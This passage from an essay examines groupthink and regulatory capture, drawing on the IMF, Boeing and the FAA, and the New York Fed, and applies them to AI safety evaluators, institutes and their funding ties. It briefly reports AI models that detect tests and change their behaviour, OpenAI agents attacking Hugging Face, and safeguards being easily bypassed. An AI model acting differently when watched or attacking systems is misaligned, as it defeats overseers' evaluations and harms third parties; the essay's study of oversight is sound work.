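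People inside the IMF did object, but no one had clear responsibility for following up on their objections. In August 2005 its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, warned at a conference of central bankers that financial innovation could leave countries more exposed to a crisis. The IMF put the speech on its website, but his concerns had no effect on its work programme or its main publications. Several board members thought the published outlook was too optimistic. Most of the staff who reviewed a 2006 report were not convinced by its claim that innovation had made banks more resilient.

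The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office blamed much of the failure on groupthink among a cohesive body of macroeconomists, who believed that markets would largely discipline themselves. It also suspected "intellectual capture", because staff were sometimes in awe of the authorities' expertise and knew they had better data. This is close to Baron's third condition. Senior staff also said that strongly contrarian views could "ruin one's career", and many believed there were limits to how far they could criticise the IMF's largest shareholders.

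Groupthink alone doesn't explain which countries the IMF warned, since economists who were simply blind to financial risk would have missed it everywhere. The IMF repeatedly warned some smaller countries whose weaknesses were similar to those of larger ones. The unit that covered both Ireland and Britain raised concerns about Ireland that it did not discuss in Britain. The IMF also left advanced economies out of an exercise to identify countries at risk of a crisis, and some senior officials said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments that they were on the list. Deference to powerful members fits these facts better than a shared mistake, though the IMF also had more experience with the kinds of trouble that emerging economies tend to have.

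The IMF's managing director accepted the criticism and called the failure humbling. He broadly endorsed the recommendations and suggested that the IMF invite outside experts, including some known to disagree with it, to comment on staff reports. The executive board also broadly agreed with the findings.

The staff were less convinced. In a reply that the IMF (2011) printed with the evaluation, they called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". They said they had arguably considered contrarian views but wrongly judged them weaker than the much larger body of mainstream evidence. Most financial experts from other countries and backgrounds had missed the crisis too. Those who had seen it coming were mostly macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities, much like the IMF's own staff. The staff also warned that an organisation told to stress risks will raise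 more false alarms, and that governments will then pay less attention.

The staff had a good point that a more diverse workforce might well have made the same mistake, because the mistake was so common outside the IMF. But their reply doesn't explain why the IMF was franker with Ireland than with Britain, or why nobody followed up the chief economist's warning.

### How alike AI safety institutions are

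AI safety institutions recruit from a small pool of people, many of whom have worked for several of them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced links between AI companies, evaluators and charities that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much of the research on AI risk. It found that the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum shared staff, board members and funders. One METR board member had been METR's chief operating officer and a founding adviser to Transluce. The chief executive of Guidelight had advised OpenAI, worked at a research centre at Georgetown University and run the AI programme of a philanthropic organisation. According to Bak-Coleman, such careers are not unusual in the field.

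Bak-Coleman is not a neutral observer and dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims". Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the map of connections is incomplete. Some forum members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, don't fit the pattern. But readers can check the individual connections against the sources.

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that people interested in effective altruism and existential risk had merged into a single community around AI safety, sustained by online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, a neighbouring field that concentrates on present harms such as bias. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields.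 Specialists in any field mostly write with one another, so these figures would be more informative if compared with the same count for other pairs of fields, such as two branches of medicine.

All of this evidence is about ties and backgrounds, but people with similar backgrounds can disagree. AI safety institutions publicly disagree about some very large questions. The Future of Life Institute has called for a pause in AI development, while other members of the same community work at the companies it wants to pause.

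Loud disagreement doesn't rule out groupthink, though. IMF economists argued about exchange rates and budget deficits while most of them took the soundness of the big banks for granted. An equivalent assumption in AI safety might be that tests of a finished model reveal most of what people need to know about its dangers. Institutions could argue for years about how to run such tests without asking whether they were testing at the right stage. But Apollo Research, which had made its name by testing models, did question this assumption in 2026, arguing that such testing starts too late.

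Defenders of the field can reasonably reply that its experts agree because the evidence is good, as competent chemists agree when they test the same sample. Shared careers and funders are compatible with both this explanation and groupthink, so more examples of them can't show which is correct.

An experiment could test whether groupthink weakens evaluators' criticism. Suppose several evaluators have endorsed the way a company guards a model against misuse. A researcher could remove the company's name from the evidence and give it to AI safety evaluators and to safety engineers from other fields, such as aviation. The researcher would plant a serious flaw in some copies. Everyone would write down a verdict alone, and then the evaluators would agree on a joint statement.

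If the evidence explains their agreement, the evaluators should catch the planted flaws at least as often as the outsiders do, and should be no more lenient when they know who built the model. If they miss flaws that outsiders catch, they probably share a blind spot. If they note a flaw in private but leave it out of the joint statement, they are suppressing doubts, as some of Kennedy's advisers did before the Bay of Pigs. Comparing private and joint verdicts is more reliable than comparing evaluators with outsiders, because engineers from other fields might miss a flaw only because they don't know AI.

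### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

One popular remedy for groupthink is to appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against whatever the group prefers. This is easy to arrange, and no one has to hold an unpopular opinion. It also seems to be better than nothing. According to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) summary of Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier experiments, people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not.

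The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an appointed critic works as well as a sincere one. She describes her first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants used computers to discuss compensation for an injury in groups of four, but the researchers had written the other three members' messages in advance. Two of those members favoured a low payment, as the participant did, and the third either agreed or argued for a high one. In some groups this dissenter appeared sincere, and in others the experimenter had openly asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in their effect had to come from what participants believed about the person making them.

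Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly listed more reasons for the opinion they already held, whereas sincere dissent has tended to make people think more widely. A devil's advocate could therefore leave a group more confident in a mistake.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate is more effective when the group knows what that person really thinks. Groups knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know either way. The researchers counted and graded the participants' solutions, and sincere dissent beat all three versions of the role. Even an advocate who was known to believe the argument did worse than someone who had raised it unprompted, so the assignment itself seems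 to weaken the effect. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

Those participants were reacting to a script, whereas *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) examines real discussions among 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. The researchers formed groups of three in which either everyone preferred the same option beforehand or one person differed from the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers then measured how strongly each group favoured information that supported its preferred option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Confidence accounted for an important part of the effect, which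 makes sense because people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to look for evidence against it. In related work with groups of two to seven people, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) found that the bias sets in once a group has reached even a preliminary decision, so a panel of evaluators would do well to delay its first vote.

A dissenter can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Each member received only part of the information, so a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started out divided did better, even when every member's first choice was wrong, because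 disagreement led them to share more of what they knew. By this logic, a sceptic such as Gyges could improve a panel's verdict on Anthropic even if the sceptic were wrong about the company.

It seems hard to get the same benefit from training as from real disagreement. Klocke (2007) found that training did not improve groups' decisions, while initial disagreement made members evaluate information with less bias. Personal responsibility may help more. In a 1991 study, Kroon and colleagues told some groups that members would have to answer for the decision. These groups found it harder to agree, but made better and less risky decisions, especially when members were accountable as individuals. A 1992 follow-up found some similar effects among men but not among women, so the result may not be very robust.

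For AI safety, these experiments support choosing reviewers who already disagree over appointing a devil's advocate. A company would probably learn more from an outside reviewer who thinks a release is a mistake than from an employee asked to argue against it. The IMF's managing director seems to have reached a similar conclusion when he proposed inviting known critics to comment.

Disagreement can also do damage. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 78 articles, found that disagreement about strategy among top managers was, on balance, bad for their organisations. InnovationMap gives two reasons from the research: managers who disagree start to distrust one another, and they then share less information. The opposite happened in the job-candidate experiment, where the members had no history of conflict or rivalry. Poor performance may also cause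 some of the disagreement, since managers of a failing company have more to argue about.

Managers who argue about a strategy have to carry it out together afterward. Outside reviewers of an AI model do not, so they can probably tolerate more open conflict. Embedded evaluators are closer to the managers' position, because they work beside company staff for months and rely on them for information that they could lose after a serious quarrel.

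## Regulatory capture and how to tell when it has happened

Groupthink can mislead an overseer even when no outsider benefits, whereas *regulatory capture* involves an outsider who gains from the mistake and helped cause it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses the term for cases in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly steers regulation, or the way officials apply it, away from the public interest and towards its own. Most government AI institutes have no binding rules to apply, but a company could still steer what they test and report.

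Capture comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the captured regulation than with none, and strong if the public would do better to scrap or replace it. They suspect weak capture is common. A partly captured overseer may therefore still be worth having.

### Favours, information and outlook

The oldest theory of capture is about material self-interest. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries in effect acquire regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit. Licensing rules, for example, can keep newcomers out of a trade. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) likewise expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape AI laws that end up protecting them from competitors.

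An industry can also gain by weakening regulation, which Carpenter and Moss call *corrosive capture*. An agency might relax an expensive rule or stop enforcing it. People who worry about AI institutes usually fear this kind of capture, in which tests are too easy or bad results are never published.

Officials may favor the industry they regulate because they hope for a better-paid job there or because it provides part of their agency's budget, though they seldom take bribes. A company can also lobby legislators to put pressure on the agency they oversee.

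In informational capture, the overseer depends on facts that only the company can supply. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes research on two versions of this. An agency may lack the means to check what companies tell it, or companies may send it so much complex material that it can't find what matters. Investigators of the Fukushima accident blamed a similar dependence for some failings of Japan's nuclear regulators.

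*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent AI models can detect a test and change their behaviour, so an overseer might misjudge a model even with full access to its internal workings. An institute fooled in this way has a serious problem, but it is a case of capture only if the company intended the deception.

Kwak writes about *cultural capture*, in which officials come to see the world as the industry does. He describes three ways this happens: officials trust people they regard as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people they know socially. In one experiment he cites, participants gave more money to members of their own group than to outsiders, even though the groups were artificial. In another, partners deciding how much money to return gave more back to students with higher social status.

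These experiments involved small sums and no regulators, so they show only that such influences exist. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's regulator.

The AI institutes' staff often come from the same small circle as the companies' staff, which makes cultural capture plausible. But it is the hardest form of capture to prove because, as Kwak concedes, officials who adopt an industry's opinion usually have a respectable argument for it.

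### How large a reward keeps an overseer honest

Economists have a simple model of the material form. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, showed how an organisation suffers when a supervisor and the people it supervises form a coalition and keep information from those above them. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied the idea to regulators. In a stripped-down version:

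1. A supervisor finds proof of a fault. It can hide the proof but cannot forge any.
2. If the supervisor reports the fault, the firm loses an amount L.
3. The firm would spend anything up to L on favours to prevent the report. Favours lose value on the way, because an illegal payment has to be disguised and a future job may never materialise. Only a share k of what the firm spends reaches the supervisor.
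4. The supervisor also gets a reward s for reporting.

The most the firm can usefully offer is worth kL to the supervisor, so the supervisor reports the fault only if

s ≥ kL

Suppose the firm would lose $10 million and k is 0.2. The reward for reporting must then be worth at least $2 million. If it is worth only $1.5 million, the firm can spend $8 million on favours worth $1.6 million to the supervisor. The supervisor gains $100,000 by staying silent, the firm saves $2 million, and the public never hears about the fault.

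Few officials earn close to $2 million for an honest report, so s has to include professional pride, reputation and the wish to do the job well. Governments mostly try to lower k instead, by restricting gifts and later jobs. If such rules cut k to 0.01, s needs to be worth only $100,000. But if an unfavorable report would delay an AI model and cost its developer $1 billion, s would need to be worth $10 million even with k at 0.01.

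A second examiner helps because the first supervisor's silence is worth less to the firm when someone else may report the fault. If there is a 50% chance that the $10 million fault will come out anyway, that silence saves the firm only $5 million on average, and the necessary reward falls from $2 million to $1 million.

Laffont and Tirole's main conclusion is that those who design regulation should respond to the threat of capture by reducing what interest groups stand to win or lose from it. In their model, this means letting regulated firms keep less of what they save by cutting costs, which gives firms less reason to cut them. The threat of capture can therefore harm society even if nobody ever accepts a favour. They also find that an industry has more power when it benefits from its overseers' ignorance, which is worrying for AI, since the companies understand the technology far better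 than any government does.

The inequality applies only to deliberate silence, though. A larger reward won't help when a supervisor sincerely believes that a fault is harmless, because they see nothing to report.

### What counts as proof

Lenient regulation is easy to find and so is an industry with something to gain from it. Carpenter and Moss think scholars have too often treated the two together as proof of capture. They ask anyone who alleges it to do three things:

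- define the public interest in a way that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

A famous letter that scholars have long quoted as evidence of capture fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new commission that regulated railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, that the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would come to share the railways' view as it aged. As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter shows only what one interested party predicted, so it isn't evidence of what the commission did.

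They are almost as cautious about the old US Civil Aeronautics Board, which restricted competition between airlines. They think it may be the American case that comes closest to full proof of capture, but even there they consider the evidence of industry action elusive.

A bad outcome doesn't prove capture either. Kwak opens with a customer who sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the lawsuit, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule supporting the bank's position, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. This looks terrible, but one can argue that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules makes credit cheaper, or that the regulator was simply interpreting the law.

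Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real cases, since companies rarely write down that they intend to corrupt their overseers. They prefer this to careless accusations, which they consider more common. Carpenter complains in ProMarket that society still hasn't agreed on the warning signs of capture. A reader deciding how much to trust an endorsement can reasonably use a lower standard than a scholar concluding that capture has occurred, because suspicion is enough reason to give the endorsement less weight.

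### Boeing and the FAA

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017, partly through Boeing's own staff. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA but stay on the company's payroll. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this programme, and the FAA office that oversaw them had just over 40. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

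The public interest is easy to define in aviation, because the FAA exists to keep aircraft safe and its rules set out how improbable a catastrophic failure has to be.

There is also evidence that some decisions moved away from that interest. In September 2020, a House of Representatives committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers, who wanted better protection for the aircraft's rudder cables. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the problem, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

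The evidence of Boeing's intent is unusually good. Minutes of a 2013 meeting show Boeing staff planning to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. According to the House committee, a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to this plan, and the committee found no sign that the FAA heard about it. Boeing also had a financial motive, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

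In January 2021 Boeing made an agreement with prosecutors to defer a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted in the agreement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements by concealing that MCAS could now operate at much lower speeds than the group believed. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

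The FAA defended delegation. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was an effective system. But in June 2020, Elwell's successor, Stephen Dickson, told senators that both Boeing and the FAA had made mistakes.

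The case comes close to meeting the whole standard on pilot training. The public interest was clear, the FAA required less training than it might have, and Boeing has admitted the deception that contributed to this. But it was informational capture at most, because the FAA staff who approved the training requirements were deceived and did not knowingly favour Boeing.

It is less certain that Boeing had captured the FAA as a whole. The managers who overruled their engineers may have honestly thought the extra protection wasn't worth the trouble. Congress had encouraged delegation for years, and the FAA had budgetary reasons to favor it. Boeing supported a 2018 law that widened delegation, but the president signed it more than a year after the FAA had certified the MAX, so the law can't explain that decision.

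The Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company were in the weakest position. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. In Tirole's model, k is high for such people because the firm already controls their salaries and promotions, so it can reward them without disguised payments or distant promises.

### The New York Fed's examiners

Examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York work inside the largest banks for long periods. In his September essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors like these, so the supervisors' history is especially relevant to AI.

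In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent the financial crisis. Beim interviewed about two dozen people, mostly staff. He described examiners who deferred to the banks and employees who were afraid to contradict their superiors. The need for consensus led staff to soften their reports and demand less of the banks. One employee claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up. His report was confidential until the official inquiry into the crisis released it.

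Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as one of a new group of specialist examiners and began examining Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. One of them, Michael Silva, pointed to the section on conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

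Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts. In one, Silva describes a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". Fed staff raise the deal only gently with Goldman, and afterwards worry that they pushed too hard.

The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had fired Segarra for her performance. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. A court threw out Segarra's lawsuit in 2014, and her appeal failed in 2015. The judges ruled that the whistleblower law she relied on didn't cover her complaint, so they never decided whether her finding was right.

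Dudley told a Senate hearing in November 2014 that an examiner was more like a fire warden than a police officer on patrol. He meant that an examiner's job is mainly to make sure a bank is well run and unlikely to fail, and less to catch offenders. On this view, a good relationship with the bank serves the public, because the bank will tell more to an examiner it trusts. The Federal Reserve Board nevertheless announced a review of whether examiners' dissenting opinions reached its decision makers.

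By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence of capture is much weaker for the New York Fed than in the Boeing case. Dudley and his critics disagreed about what the public interest required. Beim gathered good evidence about attitudes, but little that tied them to particular decisions. Segarra's dispute was about a specific decision, but people could reasonably disagree about it, and journalists chose which parts of the recordings to publish. The largest gap is that the published recordings don't show Goldman asking for a milder finding or for Segarra's removal, and the pressure on her came from her own managers.

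Cultural capture and ordinary caution in a hierarchical organisation both fit these facts well. A study could distinguish them by comparing examiners new to a bank with colleagues who had been there for years. If relationships with bank staff make examiners more lenient, the newcomers should report more problems from the same evidence. If the cause is caution within the hierarchy, both groups should record similar problems in their notes but omit them from the final report.

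### The UK institute's need for access

The UK AI Security Institute, which can test models only with the companies' consent, has said since 2024 that it isn't a regulator and doesn't declare models safe. Rost notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, reviews medical devices before companies may sell them and can later withdraw its authorisation. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) observes that outside evaluators, including national institutes, often get more restricted access than a company's own testers.

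A company that disliked an institute's findings could give it less time with the next model, or none. This threat would be easy for the company to make and serious for the institute, whose work depends on having models to test. In the collusion model, favours lose value on their way to the supervisor. Access may instead be worth more to the institute than what the company gives up by granting it, which would put k above one and make it very easy for the company to secure the institute's silence.

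Dependence on this scale is a reason for suspicion because it creates a motive and an opportunity for capture, but it doesn't show that capture has happened. The institute's publications are mixed evidence. In May 2024 it reported that every model whose safeguards it had tested was highly vulnerable to basic attempts to bypass them, but it identified the models only by colours. It may have withheld the names to protect its access, or to avoid telling attackers which model to choose. Later that year it published joint reports with its American counterpart that named models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

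In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on security risks, not bias or freedom of speech. On the same day the government announced a partnership with Anthropic that it hoped would improve public services and help the economy. A government that wants investment from AI companies has reasons to keep them happy, and those reasons may influence an institute inside one of its departments. There is no public evidence that a company asked for the narrower focus.

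### The US centre's ties to the White House

The American institute has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change came after the president ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

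The centre's work changed along with its name in 2025. Mehta writes that the centre shifted towards standards and innovation and focused its testing on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. It has no enforcement powers and cannot make companies report incidents.

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

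An Associated Press story on November 8 added that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), attributed this to two former officials who did not want to be named. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

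The same story describes a struggling organisation. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has filled in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

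Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Their argument has some merit, because an institute that has no power to compel companies may get more cooperation from them if they know the White House backs it.

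Not disclosing test results is a move away from the public interest, if that interest includes knowing how dangerous these systems are. It also benefits any company whose model did badly. But both news reports attribute the new arrangements to government officials, and neither describes a company asking for them. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence so far points to political control and does not establish capture by the industry.

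Dependence on a government distorts criticism differently from dependence on companies. An institute that companies had captured would go easy on everyone who gave it access, whereas one under political control would go easy on the government's friends and be harsh with the government's rivals. The institute's favourites could then change after an election.

One of the centre's most critical public reports, in September 2025, was about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. The commerce secretary presented the report as proof of American superiority. The findings may be correct, but publishing them took no political courage. An equally critical report about an American company that the president favours would be better evidence of independence.

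By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which seems to count against the view that the companies want it weak. OpenAI may sincerely want competent testing, or it may want a feeble regulator to protect it from a stronger one, which is why Olney advised his client to keep the railway commission. Whether OpenAI also supports giving the centre power to demand models and publish its findings would be more revealing.

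### What experts on AI policy suspect

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) is an early study of capture in American AI policy. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts about which outcomes would amount to capture and how companies might bring them about. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, companies' influence on academics in 10, the management of information in 9, and cultural capture through the companies' status in 7.

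Seventeen interviews can show what informed people suspect, but not how often it happens. The experts may also have drawn on the same sources.

Events since 2024 have confirmed their fears about the outcome. The White House accord of September 2026 relies on what Trump called "tremendous self-policing", and when the Associated Press story appeared, his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. The centre that might have monitored them had no permanent director and was publishing nothing.

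The cause is still uncertain, because a president who dislikes regulation could produce the same result without help from the industry. The evidence in Boeing's case is more persuasive because it includes minutes of a meeting, a record of what the company told its regulator, and an admission of what it hid. For an AI institute, the closest equivalents would be its correspondence with companies and the drafts of its reports. Researchers could compare what testers first wrote with what the institute published, and check who asked for each change. They can't do this for CAISI's latest tests, because it has published no reports on them.

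## Money, jobs and personal ties between companies and evaluators

Companies and evaluators rarely write down an intention to soften their criticism of each other, but they publish many of the ties that could lead them to do so. A few of these ties instead give an evaluator a reason to be harsher on the company it is evaluating.

### Companies that pay for their own evaluation

Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate Anthropic's models. Under the partnership they announced in September 2026, an Accenture business called Faculty will attack the models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intended. Anthropic wrote that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that the money should come from a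 shared pool or from governments, and that it would pay directly because neither existed yet, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The two companies do other business together. Anthropic (2025) had announced nine months earlier that they would form a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's model. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. One part of Accenture therefore earns money by bringing Claude to clients while another part tests Claude for danger. Accenture could lose sales as well as the evaluation contract if it reported an adverse finding.

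Accenture does not seem to meet the AI Evaluator Forum letter's condition that an evaluator have no other significant business with the company. It is less clear whether Accenture meets Anthropic's own condition that evaluators not depend on Anthropic financially or operationally. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, it would add only about 0.3% a year to Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion, so Accenture could survive losing this client far more easily than METR could survive losing access to models. But the people who would write an unfavourable report, and the colleagues it would hurt most, work in Faculty and the joint business group, which are much smaller than Accenture as a whole.

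Some specialist evaluators also think companies should pay them. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks for the fair market value of its work. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, and it accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. These rules prevent a company from buying a particular verdict, but the company can still hire a different evaluator next time.

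METR takes no payment from the companies. It assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement before the model's release (METR, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR free tokens, or units of model use, for its October assessment, and that METR spent them mostly on data analysis. Free tokens give an evaluator little incentive to be lenient if it uses them up on the evaluation. But an evaluator that charges nothing still has to pay its staff, usually with money from donors.

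### Donors who own part of the industry

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic money as unpredictable and too scarce to support evaluation on the necessary scale. Some of it comes from people who work at AI companies. In 2025, Anthropic employees provided 32% of Transluce's revenue from their personal holdings, and OpenAI employees provided another 6%, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations as of the policy's last update in November 2026.

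In its defence, Transluce says all these gifts were unrestricted. Its policy forbids funding that would give a donor editorial control or put any subject off limits. Donors therefore have no contractual power over a report, though they can decline to give again. That threat would be serious if one person had given the whole 32%, but much less so if the money had come from a hundred people. The policy gives the percentages but not the number of donors.

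The percentages may also understate how much of Transluce's money comes from people who profit when AI companies do well. Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for an AI developer when they gave. The 32% would therefore exclude outside investors and anyone who left Anthropic with valuable shares and donated a month later.

Transluce has been one of OpenAI's embedded assessors since November 2026, yet it received more than five times as much money from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, as from OpenAI's own employees. If donors influence Transluce, this could make it harsher towards OpenAI and gentler towards Anthropic. Transluce promises to disclose, with each evaluation, any funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees, so readers can at least look for this pattern.

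Bak-Coleman sees the same structure across the field, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that set up evaluators. To show how this looks from outside, Bak-Coleman imagines the companies as BP and Shell, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funding an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". Few readers would trust that evaluator's reports on oil.

Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charities and can no longer profit personally. This reasonably addresses private greed, but the charity's budget may still depend on the shares' value. A better objection to the comparison with oil companies is that an AI company employee who donates to a safety evaluator is probably more worried about AI than most colleagues, and may want tough tests. An oil company that funds research on oil is less likely to want unfavorable results.

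### Anthropic's investment in Goodfire

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, well before OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its four embedded assessors. Anthropic may therefore still own part of a company that assesses its competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that the public announcements don't reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

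Anthropic's investment in Goodfire gives Goodfire little reason to flatter OpenAI. If anything, Anthropic would benefit from a damaging report because it competes with OpenAI. Goodfire's praise for OpenAI therefore deserves somewhat more weight because of the investment, and its criticism somewhat less. OpenAI might also worry that an assessor with access to its systems could pass something useful to Anthropic. It chose Goodfire anyway, and Mowshowitz considered all four assessors good picks. If Goodfire evaluated Anthropic, the investment would give it more reason to be lenient.

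### Staff moves and a marriage

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges quotes this acknowledgement and credits METR with candour, but thinks the disclosure understates the problem.

People move between companies and evaluators in both directions. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Bak-Coleman found a former OpenAI employee among the contributors to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI. Another researcher had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the GPT-4o system card, then helped write a Transluce report on tests of GPT-4o. During METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, one evaluator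 was discussing a job with Anthropic.

Former employees know where a company keeps its records and which questions its staff would rather avoid. They may also have friends there, or shares they haven't sold. Those who left in anger could be biased against the company. Someone who hopes to join the company has a simpler conflict, because offending it could hurt their chances of being hired.

The best-known family tie concerns METR's investigation of OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that the spouse had joined the board after the investigation ended.

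The timing matters because an investigator whose spouse already sat on the board would have had a much clearer conflict. The reply doesn't cover when the spouse and OpenAI began to discuss the appointment. Nothing in Curi's report suggests that the marriage affected the findings, but an outsider has no way to check, which is why many professions avoid such ties even when they trust the individuals.

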